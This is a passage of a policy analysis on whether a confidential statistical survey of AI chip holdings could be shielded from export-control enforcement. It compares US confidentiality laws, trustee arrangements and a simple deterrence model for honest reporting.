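| BIS survey of AI developers, January 2024 | Developers of the largest models | Defense Production Act | Finished; BIS may still hold the answers | Both |
| Quarterly reports on models and clusters | Developers and cluster owners | Defense Production Act | Proposed in 2024, never final | Both, if BIS had adopted it |
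| Foreign cloud customers | US cloud companies | Emergency economic powers | Proposed in 2024, not final under Biden | Enforcement |
| Monthly reports on chip shipments | Exporters to five countries | Export Control Reform Act | In force since 19 November 2026 | Enforcement |
| Export declarations | Exporters | Title 13, chapter 9 | In force | Both |
| Cryptocurrency-mining survey | Commercial miners | Federal energy law | Withdrawn in 2024; EIA agreed to destroy the data | None |
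| EIA commercial buildings survey | Owners and managers, voluntarily | CIPSEA pledge | Continuing | Statistics only |
| EIA power plant form | Plants of at least 1 megawatt | Federal energy law | In force; mostly public | Both |
| EU data-centre database | Data centres of at least 500 kilowatts | Energy Efficiency Directive | In force | Both |
| EU notices of large training runs | AI developers | AI Act | In force | Enforcement |
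| Census questions on business use of AI | Sampled businesses | Title 13, section 9 | Continuing | Statistics only |

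## Could a compute statistics programme make the same promise and be believed?

None of the surveys that the law bars law enforcement from using counts AI chips. A programme that did could collect a quarterly return from every company that runs AI chips in the United States with the combined speed of at least 10,000 of Nvidia's H100s. At about 1.4 kilowatts per chip, 10,000 H100s draw about 14 megawatts, whether in one data centre or several. The return would ask how many chips of each type the company held on the last day of the quarter, how many chip-hours it used itself, and how many it sold. It would also ask how those hours were divided between training AI models, running them and other work. The agency would publish only national totals.

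The company that runs the chips would report them, not its landlord or its customers, so that leased machines weren't counted twice. Statisticians could also run a crude check on the answers. A quarter has about 2,190 hours, so an operator with 40,000 chips can't have supplied more than about 87.6 million chip-hours. If it reports 100 million, at least one of its figures is wrong. The check won't catch an operator that leaves out both the chips and the hours for a whole building. The question about use would produce the weakest figures, because a cloud operator often doesn't know what its customers run.

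Chip fleets grow fast enough to justify a quarterly survey, but answering one from the Census Bureau would be voluntary in practice unless Congress added a new provision to Title 13.

### A few large respondents

A household census can estimate a missing answer from similar households, but a chip survey would have few similar companies to use. The threshold here is lower than the one BIS proposed in 2024 and would cover more companies, but a handful would probably still hold most of the chips.

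Suppose operators hold five million chips in all, and the largest, with 1.25 million, refuses to answer. The agency has to guess its figure, and a 20% error in that guess makes the national total wrong by 250,000 chips, or 5%. If the true total grew by 10% that quarter, the error is about half as big as the growth the survey is meant to measure. Other companies might then drop out, since having fewer contributors to a total makes it easier to work out what each one reported.

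A householder may read only the sentence about confidentiality on the form, but a cloud operator's lawyers will read the statute. In CIPSEA, they will find a clause that lets inconsistent later laws override the act. They will also worry that a shareholder suing the company would want to compare its statistical return with what it told investors, and that a rival might argue the company gave up its claim to a trade secret by giving the figure to an agency.

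Some respondents may be under investigation when the form arrives. On 30 September 2026 an official of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed to Reuters that the commission was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers. Even if the inquiry has nothing to do with chip counts, a lawyer defending one of these companies would hesitate to let its staff send the government a voluntary, unaudited estimate. The lawyer also could not tell the company to throw away its file copies, as some companies did after *St. Regis*, because destroying records that investigators are likely to want can be a crime.

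The government would also have a stronger national-security argument for seeing these returns than it has for most business surveys, since it already restricts advanced chips on security grounds. A chip survey could state an exception for defence agencies, as the Bureau of Mines did on its forms, which would be more honest than making a promise the government might not keep. But an operator with Chinese customers would probably see little value in a promise with that exception.

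### Who would hold the returns

The custodian is the person or body that holds the returns. The table compares the main candidates.

| Host | Who could order disclosure | Who appoints the custodian | What happens when enforcers ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau, Title 13 | Nobody, for enforcement, without a new act of Congress; the Commerce Secretary might let sworn BIS staff look | The president, with Senate approval | The Bureau must refuse |
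| EIA, CIPSEA pledge | The agency head, if the company consents | The president, with Senate approval | The EIA must refuse, but BIS could cite the 2018 export-control law |
| BIS, present powers | The president or the Commerce Secretary, depending on the law used | The president, with Senate approval; the same person runs enforcement | BIS agents can already use the returns |
| New statistical unit inside BIS | The agency head, if the company consents | Probably BIS or the Commerce Secretary | The unit must refuse its own colleagues |
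| Trustee hired by a statistical agency | The agency, within the limits of CIPSEA | The agency, by contract | The trustee must refuse |
| Trustee hired by the companies | A court, by enforcing a subpoena | The companies | The trustee must comply or fight in court |

The existing statistical agencies have the strongest legal protections for their data and long experience refusing requests for records. Their weakness is that the president chooses who runs them. Franklin Roosevelt's administration forced out a census director who opposed opening the records, and in 2026 an acting director was running the Census Bureau amid disputes over its independence. The Bureau may also lack the staff to design a new survey, since NPR reports that it has lost statisticians and economists to federal workforce cuts.

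The EIA has a practical advantage because it could still add noise to a total that might reveal one operator's figure. A Commerce Department order bans adding noise to published figures, but it applies only to the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), and the EIA belongs to another department. The Census Bureau is still working out what to use instead, and a notice on its guide to protecting company data, *Data Privacy on Businesses & the Economy*, warns that the guidance is "no longer current". The Association of Public Data Users' *Explaining Department Administrative Order "Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products"* (2026) adds that the ban could affect other agencies indirectly, because they have tended to adopt methods the Census Bureau developed. A new administration could also revoke the order, as Montana Public Radio points out, so a company can't assume that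 today's publication rules will last.

BIS could start soonest because the Defense Production Act already lets it compel answers, but the act would not keep those answers from BIS's own agents. The director of OMB can also direct one agency to share information with another, a power that goes back to the Federal Reports Act. Under the U.S. Code, CIPSEA leaves this power in place for disclosures that are "not inconsistent with any applicable law". A CIPSEA pledge would rule out sharing for enforcement, but the Defense Production Act's confidentiality clause might not.

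BIS could instead set up a separate office for chip statistics. Section 3562 of CIPSEA tells OMB to designate "agencies or organizational units" as statistical ones, so the office would not have to be its own agency. If OMB recognised it, the Commerce Department would have to support its independence under the Trust Regulation. Operators would still have reasons to doubt the promise. Under the same section, the agency that collected the data writes the rules for disclosing them, subject to OMB's approval, so BIS could end up drafting the rules that keep returns from the rest of the bureau. The criminal penalty applies to staff who disclose a return to someone "not entitled to receive it", and an official who showed one to an enforcement colleague might argue that it had never left the bureau. If that argument succeeded, using the return in a case would be unlawful but not a crime.

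The National Academies advise statistical agencies to keep control of where their data are stored when a department merges its computer systems. A small compute statistics office would have to demand that control from the people who set its budget. Congress could help by writing the separation into law, as it did for the FTC's Line of Business survey.

If a statistical agency hires an outside trustee, such as a university or an accounting firm, as its agent under CIPSEA, the law binds the trustee's staff as it binds civil servants. The agency could still end the contract and take the returns back, so the trustee would be more likely to see a breach than to prevent one. If the companies hire the trustee, it can cite only a contract in court, and in the New Jersey income experiment a promise of confidentiality gave the contractor no ground for refusing a subpoena.

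Two trustees could also produce the total without either of them seeing an operator's return. Each operator would choose two random numbers that add up to its chip count and send one to each trustee. An operator with 40,000 chips might send 71,000 to one and minus 31,000 to the other. Each trustee would add up the numbers it received, and the two sums together would give the exact national total. Once both trustees had deleted the numbers, nobody could use them to recover an operator's figure. However, statisticians could not spot or query a typing error, such as 4,000 instead of 40,000. Anyone who obtained both sets of files before the trustees deleted them could also reconstruct the returns.

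### The cyber incident reporting law

The most recent American model for such a promise is the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), which Congress passed in March 2022. It will require many companies to tell the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) about serious attacks within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24 hours. By reporting an attack, a company may be admitting that it neglected its security, and a regulator could punish it for that.

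Congress therefore barred federal, state, local and tribal governments from using information about an attack to regulate the company concerned, or to take enforcement action against it, if they obtained the information "solely through reporting directly to the Agency" (6 U.S.C. § 681e).

Some limit of this kind is necessary. Without it, a company could report an attack and then stop its regulator from using the same facts when a customer complained about them. But the section doesn't specify when the regulator must have had its other source. Suppose a bank regulator reads a report that CISA has shared for security purposes, demands the bank's server logs because of it, and finds evidence of the same attack in them. The regulator could argue that it no longer has the information solely through the report. The bank would reply that the regulator would never have asked for the logs without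 it. The wording allows both arguments and doesn't specify who has to prove where the information came from. The aviation rule on pilots' reports to NASA is clearer, because it also covers anything derived from a report.

The word "directly" is also a problem. Companies will be able to report to certain other agencies instead of CISA, according to the National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026), and federal agencies must pass incident reports to CISA within 24 hours. A regulator that received the report first did not get it through reporting directly to CISA, so a company that reports to the regulator instead may lose the protection. The ban also does not apply if a regulator expressly lets companies use their CISA reports to satisfy its own reporting rules.

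Even where the ban applies, officials may use reports to investigate and prosecute crimes arising from the attack, to respond to a specific threat of serious economic harm, and to inform new cybersecurity regulations. The ban therefore falls short of a statistical firewall. A chip survey with the same permitted uses would give BIS broad scope to use the responses for enforcement, since export violations can be crimes.

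CIRCIA protects a company's paperwork better than Title 13. No court or regulator may receive in evidence a report, or any draft, message or other record that the company created "for the sole purpose" of preparing it. That would cover the attached sheet that Walter Ryan refused to protect in 1962, but not a spreadsheet that the finance department also used for its budget. Under the act, sending in a report also does not waive legal privilege or trade-secret protection, which answers one of the cloud operator's worries.

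CISA can question a company that it suspects of hiding an attack, and govinfo's text of the act gives the answers the same protection as a report. If the company holds out until CISA subpoenas it, the act lets CISA's director pass those answers to prosecutors and regulators. This rewards cooperation, but companies must confide in an agency with enforcement powers, unlike pilots who report to NASA. Emil Sayegh, who runs a security company, says in Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Infrastructure Braces for New Cyber Reporting Rules* (2026) that the law will make CISA "a meaningful enforcement authority".

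It is too early to know how courts will read "solely" or whether companies will trust it. CISA sent its final rule to the White House on 1 October 2026, and officials were still reviewing it on 11 November, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026). Compulsory reporting can't begin until CISA publishes the rule.

### Drafting a stronger promise

A statute for the chip survey could borrow from CIRCIA, Title 13 and CIPSEA. In plain language, its main clauses might read:

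1. Officials may use a return only to produce totals of computing capacity and use, even if they could obtain the same facts by subpoena.
2. Nobody may demand a company's file copy of its return, or a worksheet made mainly to prepare it, or use either as evidence.
3. No official may open or direct an investigation using information derived from a return. If a company challenges a case on this ground, the government must prove that its evidence came from elsewhere.
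4. The agency must delete each identifiable return one year after the end of the quarter it covers.
5. The agency must publish every request for identifiable returns within 30 days, with the name of the requesting body, the legal ground and the reply.
6. A company may sue to stop a disclosure, and for damages afterwards. The agency must warn it before disclosing anything.

The exclusive-use clause mentions subpoenas, which closes the loophole that Anderson and Seltzer describe in the Bureau of Mines case. A ban on every use except producing totals would also have ruled out Brownell's plan to let his staff study the oil returns first. Naming the totals, instead of allowing any "statistical purpose", would stop an agency from matching returns against export licences to count suspected violators.

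Without a clause on file copies, investigators could demand a company's own copies of its answers to any survey outside the Census Bureau, as the FTC did with St. Regis, because the section 9 text on FindLaw makes only copies of census reports "immune from legal process". A clause covering worksheets prepared "mainly" for the survey would protect one that someone had also emailed to the finance director, which CIRCIA's "sole purpose" wording might not. It would also tempt companies to label ordinary records as survey worksheets, so the statute should state that invoices, asset registers and power bills remain open to subpoena.

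Consent is a harder problem. A company may want to release its own return, and Title 13 lets it. But BIS decides who gets export licences, and an applicant might not feel free to refuse a licensing officer who asked for a copy. Section 9 forbids officials to "require" copies, but a chip statute should also forbid licensing and enforcement staff to ask for them.

Leads are the hardest thing to police, and nobody knows which ones investigators took from the oil companies' returns. American courts already put the burden on the government in a similar situation. Prosecutors who force a witness to testify under immunity must later show that any evidence against him came from an independent source. But the court in such a case knows exactly what the witness said and when. For a chip survey, the government would need a record of when each investigation began and who had seen which return, and that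 record would miss informal remarks, such as an official mentioning over lunch that one company's figure looked odd.

Deleting returns would limit the damage from a law like section 1402, which reached answers already on file. If the agency deleted each return after a year, a similar law would expose about four returns per company instead of the company's whole history. But statisticians could no longer use old returns to correct past figures. Federal agencies generally can't destroy records without National Archives approval, so the statute would have to authorize the deletion itself. It would also have to address lawsuits, because a court may order an agency to keep records while a case is pending, and an enforcer could otherwise file a hopeless claim just to stop the deletion.

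A public log would have helped the oil companies most, because they could have objected in 1957 while the Bureau of Mines was still resisting. The log would also have to cover requests for investigations, which the 1942 order left out. CIRCIA requires CISA to publish how many times it has asked companies for information and how many subpoenas it has issued. Those figures will not include other agencies' demands on CISA, so the chip survey would need a wider log. CIPSEA already requires the Census Bureau, BEA and the Bureau of Labor Statistics to keep records identifying who has had access to confidential data, and an auditor could compare such records with the log. The agency should publish the log every quarter, even when it is empty, so that a missing issue would alert companies. A secret court order could still keep a request off the log.

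The right to sue matters because the Justice Department decides whether to bring criminal charges, and it was asking for the data in 1957 and 1991. A court can act quickly when a company has notice and money, as it did for Riot Platforms, but the judge who suspended the IRS policy did so after the IRS had disclosed the addresses. For a large cloud operator, an order stopping the disclosure would matter more than damages, which might not cover the cost of losing access to export licences.

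### Can one Congress bind the next?

The best argument against believing the promise is that a later Congress could repeal all these clauses, because one ordinary statute can't prevent another from changing it. Congress opened census records less than four months after Pearl Harbor, and education records within weeks of the September 11 attacks. The next emergency could well involve AI chips. The trade associations that won protection for file copies in 1962 might find less support in Congress if the country were in a conflict with China and the question was who had been renting chips to Chinese companies.

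A constitution can bind a legislature, and the German constitutional court struck down part of a census law in 1983. But that court was protecting a right of individuals, and American companies can't even claim the constitutional privilege against self-incrimination. They may have a property claim. Monsanto gave pesticide data to a federal regulator while a statute guaranteed that they would stay confidential, and Congress later weakened the guarantee. In 1984 the Supreme Court held that disclosing those data could amount to taking Monsanto's property, for which the government would owe compensation. So Congress can break a promise about trade secrets, though it may have to pay. But if only BIS investigators saw a chip return, the company might struggle to show that its secret had lost any value.

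Congress can at least make it harder to repeal the protection unnoticed. The chip statute could provide that no later law opens the returns unless it mentions the statute by name. A later Congress could ignore this, but the provision would give courts a reason to read a vague law narrowly, as the Justice Department's lawyers read the PATRIOT Act. CIPSEA's clause on later laws supports the opposite reading, so the chip statute should not copy it.

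The strongest reason to believe the promise is that Congress could have opened companies' census returns at any time since 1962 and has not. In that time the Supreme Court has upheld the secrecy of census data, and Congress left section 9 in place even in the 2018 export-control law. Anderson and Seltzer describe only one serious attempt to obtain business returns after 1962. It came in 1991 and concerned an agency without a law like Title 13, though they thought more research was needed on whether there were others.

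This record is good evidence about Title 13 and much weaker evidence about anything newer. It may also be incomplete, since the public did not learn about the 1943 list for more than sixty years. But if the agency deletes each return after a year, a company has to judge only whether Congress or a disobedient official is likely to expose the return before then. In peacetime the risk from Congress looks small. The risk from officials depends on who runs the agency, and companies can watch for changes there and stop answering a voluntary survey. A careful lawyer could advise a client whose chips are all legal to answer the Census Bureau but to refuse the same questions from BIS.

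## What would the promise cost regulators?

If operators answered the Census Bureau's questions about chips because BIS could not use the answers, BIS agents would know that another bureau in their own department held figures they wanted. They would miss leads, collect some of the same data again and lose time. If a protected return turned out to contain evidence of something serious, they would also share the blame for not acting on it.

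### Missed leads and lost time

Suppose an operator reports 40,000 chips at the end of March and 30,000 at the end of June, and BIS has no record of a sale or an export. An agent who saw both returns would ask where the other 10,000 chips had gone. Section 9 of Title 13 would stop him from using the returns, and by the time he found another reason to ask, the chips could be running in a data centre abroad.

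The promise's largest drawback for regulators may be that BIS could not see the survey answers. But an operator that had smuggled out 10,000 of its 40,000 chips would probably keep reporting 40,000 if it expected BIS to read the return. Answers from third parties would be more useful to an investigator. If the survey also asked chip sellers what each customer had bought, most sellers would have no reason to lie, and BIS would lose good leads by not seeing their answers. It would lose much less if the survey asked operators only about themselves.

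In the best-documented peacetime case, the Justice Department had access to the oil companies' statistical returns and still lost at trial. That does not suggest such returns are decisive, but it is only one case, and the prosecution may have failed for unrelated reasons.

Delay is easier to measure. BIS's 2024 proposal gave companies 30 days to answer its questions, though a company that resists can take much longer. The FTC needed more than five years to get the last of St. Regis's documents. But quarterly returns are slow too, and the owner of a very large cluster could finish a training run before filing that quarter's return.

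### Collecting the same figures twice

In November 1942 Bruce Fleming, an executive at an electrical heating equipment company, wrote to budget director Harold Smith in support of the Federal Reports Act. His one reservation, quoted by Anderson and Seltzer, was that many businessmen suspected the financial reports they sent to the Treasury reached the Labor Department. Smith replied that the real trouble was the "strict and rather unimaginative observance" of confidentiality, which had made it hard to stop agencies from asking for the same information twice.

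FTC chairman Edward Howrey made a similar complaint in 1953, when he said that census secrecy sometimes kept his agency from information "essential to the discharge of its statutory duties". Both men were arguing for wider access, and neither of the quoted complaints includes an estimate of the cost. Howrey acknowledged that the FTC already had legal authority to demand the same kind of figures from companies, but he objected to the expense of using it.

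Duplication can be very expensive when there are millions of respondents. In *After Six Years, Legal Obstacles Continue To Restrict Government Use* (1979), GAO, Congress's audit office, described a Census Bureau list of 5.5 million businesses. The list had lowered the cost of the Bureau's own surveys and improved their data, but census and tax confidentiality laws kept other agencies from using it. GAO asked Congress to let federal agencies and cooperating state agencies use the list for statistical purposes, which could have removed the duplication without showing anything to an enforcement agency. Congress did not act, because the Treasury opposed sharing the tax data from which the Bureau had built most of the list.

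A chip survey would have far fewer respondents. Suppose there are 40 operators, and a second return takes each of them 100 hours a quarter at $150 an hour. The extra cost is $2.4 million a year, or $60,000 per operator. These figures are invented, but the real cost would have to be many times higher to matter to companies that run tens of thousands of chips.

The chip statute should also state that protected survey returns do not count as data already available to BIS. Otherwise companies could cite the Defense Production Act's limit on duplicate requests, and BIS could lose its power to request the same data itself.

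### The blame

Before September 2001, a rule known as "the wall" barred FBI criminal investigators and intelligence agents from sharing information with each other. The Associated Press (2004) quoted an e-mail that one agent wrote in August 2001, when he could not track two future hijackers known to be in the United States. He predicted that someone would die and that, "wall or not, the public will not understand why we were not more effective".

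Attorney General John Ashcroft later called the wall "the single greatest structural cause" of the attacks, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fingers Point at an Intelligence ‘Wall’*. But a staff study for the 9/11 Commission found that blaming the failure on the Justice Department's 1995 memoranda, as Ashcroft had done, was an erroneous oversimplification, according to an account the Federation of American Scientists published when the government declassified the study.

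The wall separated two groups of investigators who were looking for the same people, whereas a statistical firewall keeps investigators away from a statistics office, but the political danger is similar. The government lowered the wall considerably after the attacks, so a rule can lose support even if people disagree about how much harm it did. The statistical agency can reduce this risk by holding less data. If operators split their figures between two trustees, no official could read an individual return, so nobody could accuse an official of ignoring one.

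### What regulators keep

The promise covers the return, but any agency with the power to ask for the underlying facts could still do so. In *Federal Trade Commission v. Orton* (1959), a federal judge in New York refused to let the FTC have a company's census forms but noted that the agency had "broad powers" to get data from the companies it regulated. BIS would likewise keep its subpoena power, its licence files and the export declarations, and it would receive the monthly chip shipment reports that its November 2026 rule requires.

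Regulators can also inspect, and inspectors who work from a schedule or choose sites at random do not need information from statistical returns. The strongest study in a Department of Labor review (2014) of inspections by the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace-safety regulator, reported that programmed inspections, which the agency schedules without waiting for a complaint, cut injury rates by 9% and injury costs by 26%. The study was not a randomised trial, so other factors may have contributed.

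Regulators can also use the published totals. Suppose sellers' records show that American operators have bought 5.5 million chips, while the survey finds 5 million in use. After allowing for small operators and scrapped chips, BIS could estimate how many have disappeared and decide how many agents to assign to the problem. This works only if operators answer honestly, so BIS would benefit from the promise too.

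### When would a firm in breach tell the truth?

A simple model can show how far the promise is likely to change what a guilty firm reports. Suppose the law requires an answer, and a firm that has broken export controls is deciding what to write. Let q be the probability, in the firm's own estimate, that an honest return will reach enforcers, and let F be the sanction for the breach. Let a be the chance that someone catches a false return, and L the penalty for the lie. On average, an honest return costs the firm q × F and a false one costs a × L. A firm that cares only about money will therefore report truthfully if

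q × F ≤ a × L

Take F = $100 million, a = 10% and L = $250,000. A false return then costs $25,000 on average, so honesty pays only if q is at most 0.025%, or one in 4,000. These values are illustrative, and the table shows how the limit on q changes under others. In the table, $10,000 is Title 13's maximum fine for a false answer. The 0.2% comes from Reliable Plant, a trade publication, which reported that OSHA audited the injury records of about 250 of the roughly 130,000 worksites it surveyed each year.

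| Case | F | a | L | Highest q at which honesty pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | $100 million | 10% | $250,000 | 0.025% (1 in 4,000) |
| Title 13's maximum fine | $100 million | 10% | $10,000 | 0.001% (1 in 100,000) |
| Audits as rare as OSHA's | $100 million | 0.2% | $250,000 | 0.0005% (1 in 200,000) |
| A minor breach | $1 million | 10% | $250,000 | 2.5% (1 in 40) |
| Frequent audits, heavy penalty | $100 million | 50% | $20 million | 10% (1 in 10) |

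In the first three cases, the firm has to be almost certain that the firewall will hold. Even under Title 13, a lawyer who knows what happened in 1942 and 1957 might not put the risk of failure below one in 4,000. On these numbers, a promise alone would not persuade a firm facing a $100 million sanction, though it could persuade one with a minor breach.

The model leaves out several things that make honesty more likely. A company caught lying to the government may lose customers and contracts. If that costs it another $10 million, q can reach about 1% in the starting case. Several employees usually know how many chips the company has, and one of them may refuse to falsify the form or may report the lie to BIS. The model predicts that a firm with nothing to hide will answer honestly whatever q is, because its F is zero. Such firms probably hold most of the chips. If the survey is voluntary,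 however, a guilty firm can decline to answer.

The biggest omission is that catching the lie may also expose the breach. The invoices that prove the operator had 60,000 chips instead of 40,000 may also show where the other 20,000 came from. A false return then costs a × (F + L), and in the starting case the operator does better by reporting honestly until q reaches about 10%, 400 times the earlier limit. This result depends on how Congress drafts the statute. If the ban on using information derived from returns also covered what auditors found while checking a false return, it would protect operators who lied and remove most of their reason to be honest. The ban should not apply to evidence of a lie, just as Title 13 and CIPSEA already let prosecutors use false answers.

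### Would the evidence exist without the promise?

If BIS agents could read every return, q would be close to 1 for a firm in breach, and the firm would do better to lie in every row of the table. Without the promise, most of the incriminating returns that an agent imagines in the Census Bureau's files would not exist. The FTC officials who asked Edwin Goldfield for census forms seem to have understood this.

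In *Jaffee v. Redmond* (1996), the U.S. Supreme Court used the same reasoning about psychotherapy. Mary Lu Redmond, a police officer, shot and killed a man on duty. His family sued and asked for the notes from about 50 counselling sessions she attended afterwards. The Court kept the notes confidential, reasoning that if courts could force therapists to testify, much of the evidence the family wanted would be "unlikely to come into being".

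Justice Antonin Scalia dissented. He asked how psychotherapy had become a thriving practice before the law protected what patients said, and whether patients had been paying to lie to their analysts. He also said the rule would cause "occasional injustice" to people who could not prove a valid claim. His objection applies to surveys too, because some firms would answer honestly without any promise, and by making the promise to those firms the government gives up evidence it could have used.

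Workplace injury records allow a test of how much reporting falls when regulators use the reports to choose whom to inspect. In late 1981, federal safety officers and those of several states began using plants' own injury records to decide which plants to inspect. A plant that recorded fewer injuries could now avoid an inspection. *The Effect of OSHA Records-Check Inspections on Reported Occupational Injuries* (Ruser and Smith, 1988) compares changes in reported injuries in states and industries with and without the new procedure. Using data on 3,059 plants that had not been inspected, it estimates that reported injury rates fell by 5 to 14% at plants that might face the checks.

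Some of that fall may have been real, if plants became safer to avoid attention. Even if it was all concealment, plants without a firewall still reported, on average, at least 86% of the injuries they would otherwise have reported. This counts against the claim that honest answers depend on the promise. But the plants risked only an inspection, not a $100 million sanction, and injured workers can expose concealment by complaining or claiming compensation. Reporting may also have fallen further at the most dangerous plants, which inspectors most wanted to find.

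A mandatory, audited chip return might therefore produce much of the evidence without any promise. If there are only a few dozen operators, auditors could visit all of them every year and check chip counts against sellers' invoices and power bills, which come from outside the company. OSHA's audits were weaker because inspectors did not always interview workers, the only source independent of the employer, and because the audits took place about two years after the injuries. ISHN, a safety trade magazine, notes that employers' injury logs tend to become more complete after an inspection, which suggests that visits improve the records.

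The audits would have to be very good. If BIS were certain to act on an honest return and auditors caught half the false ones, the penalty for lying would have to be at least as large as the sanction for the breach, which is $100 million in this example. Auditors would also struggle to check how an operator had used its chips. They can count the machines in a building, but they would depend on the operator's own logs for last quarter's training hours.

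### Emergencies

Suppose a statistician opens a return showing that a company kept 100,000 H100s training for the whole quarter. At the chips' theoretical maximum speed, that could be a single run of nearly 8 × 10^26 operations, and the company has announced no such model. She thinks the run may be dangerous, but the promise forbids her to tell anyone who could stop it.

A rule that made her keep quiet while people died would be hard to defend. In the same psychotherapy case, the U.S. Supreme Court added that confidentiality would have to give way if only disclosure could avert a serious threat of harm. The law on cyber incident reports, in the U.S. Code's *Information shared with or provided to the Federal Government*, lets officials use a report to respond to a specific threat of death or serious injury, including a terrorist act or the use of a weapon of mass destruction. NASA's promise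 to pilots also has exceptions for accidents and crimes. An absolute ban would also be politically risky, because if it contributed to a disaster, Congress might open every return, including those of companies that had done nothing wrong.

The argument against an exception is that respondents cannot predict when officials will use it. The Court rejected a rule that would have let judges weigh each patient's privacy against the need for evidence, reasoning that an uncertain privilege is "little better than no privilege at all". If a guilty firm thinks there is a 1% chance that an official will call its case an emergency, q is forty times the limit in the starting case. Officials have stretched such terms before. In 1943 the Commerce Department treated the Secret Service's request for names as part of the conduct of the war.

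The return in this example is also poor evidence, because the same chip-hours could have gone into one enormous run or a hundred small ones, and the return arrives only after the quarter has ended. In the United States the run might not be illegal, since the BIS rule that would have required companies to declare such runs never took effect.

The case for an exception is weaker for smuggled chips. Export violations are what a guilty firm fears will come out, so an exception for them would defeat the purpose of the promise. An agent could still argue that more shipments may follow and that chips are hard to recover once a foreign army has them. The cyber law's exception also covers "serious economic harm", which a BIS lawyer might apply to smuggling, so a chip statute should leave that phrase out.

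A narrow exception would still be better than an absolute ban. It could require a judge's order and a specific threat of death or serious injury that only disclosure can avert. Officials could then use the return to stop the harm, but never to penalise the company. The last condition matters most because it removes F from the company's calculation, although the company might still lose money if officials halted its work. The pledge should state the exception from the start, because respondents would probably lose less trust over a limited exception they had read about than over one that Congress passed in a panic.

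### One return or two

BIS could run a single compulsory return, audit it, use it for enforcement and publish the totals. Operators would fill in one form with one set of definitions, and BIS would hold no returns that it was barred from using for enforcement. Export declarations already work this way. But the published totals could be wrong by an unknown amount, as the injury figures may have been after 1981. Emanuel Celler expected companies to answer honestly even if several agencies could read their returns. With few respondents and annual visits, he might be right about the number of chips.

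With two separate collections, the Census Bureau could accept early estimates for its statistics, and BIS could demand verified figures when it needed them. But a firm's answer to one agency would affect its answer to the other. A firm that tells BIS it has 30,000 chips is unlikely to tell the Census Bureau 40,000, in case someone compares the forms. Honest firms would have a milder version of the problem, since their lawyers would worry that a rival could exploit a difference caused only by definitions. Protecting file copies would help, but some companies would still send the same cautious number to both agencies.

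A better arrangement would divide the questions by how easy the answers are to check. BIS could ask how many chips each operator has and verify the number by visiting. The Census Bureau could ask how the operator used them, under the full promise, because it would have to rely mostly on trust for that answer. The Bureau would also need the chip counts to check the reported hours of use, but BIS could supply them so that operators would not have to report them twice. In keeping with functional separation, BIS would receive only the published totals in return.
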